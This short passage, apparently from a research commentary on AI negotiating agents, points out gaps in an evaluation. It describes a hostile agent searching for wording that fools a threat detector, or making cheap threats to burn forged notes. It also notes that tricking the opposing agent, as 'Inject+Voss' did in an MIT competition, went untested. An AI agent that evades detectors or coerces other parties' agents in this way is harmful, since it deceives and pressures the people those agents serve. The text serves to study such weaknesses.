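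A hostile agent could search for wording that still fools the detector, or threaten to burn forged notes. It would lose almost nothing by burning forgeries, so the threat would be worth making even if Bob's agent rarely gave in. The researchers tested pointless threats and misleading uses of the word "threat", but not an opponent that tries to trick the agent it faces, as Inject+Voss did in the MIT competition.
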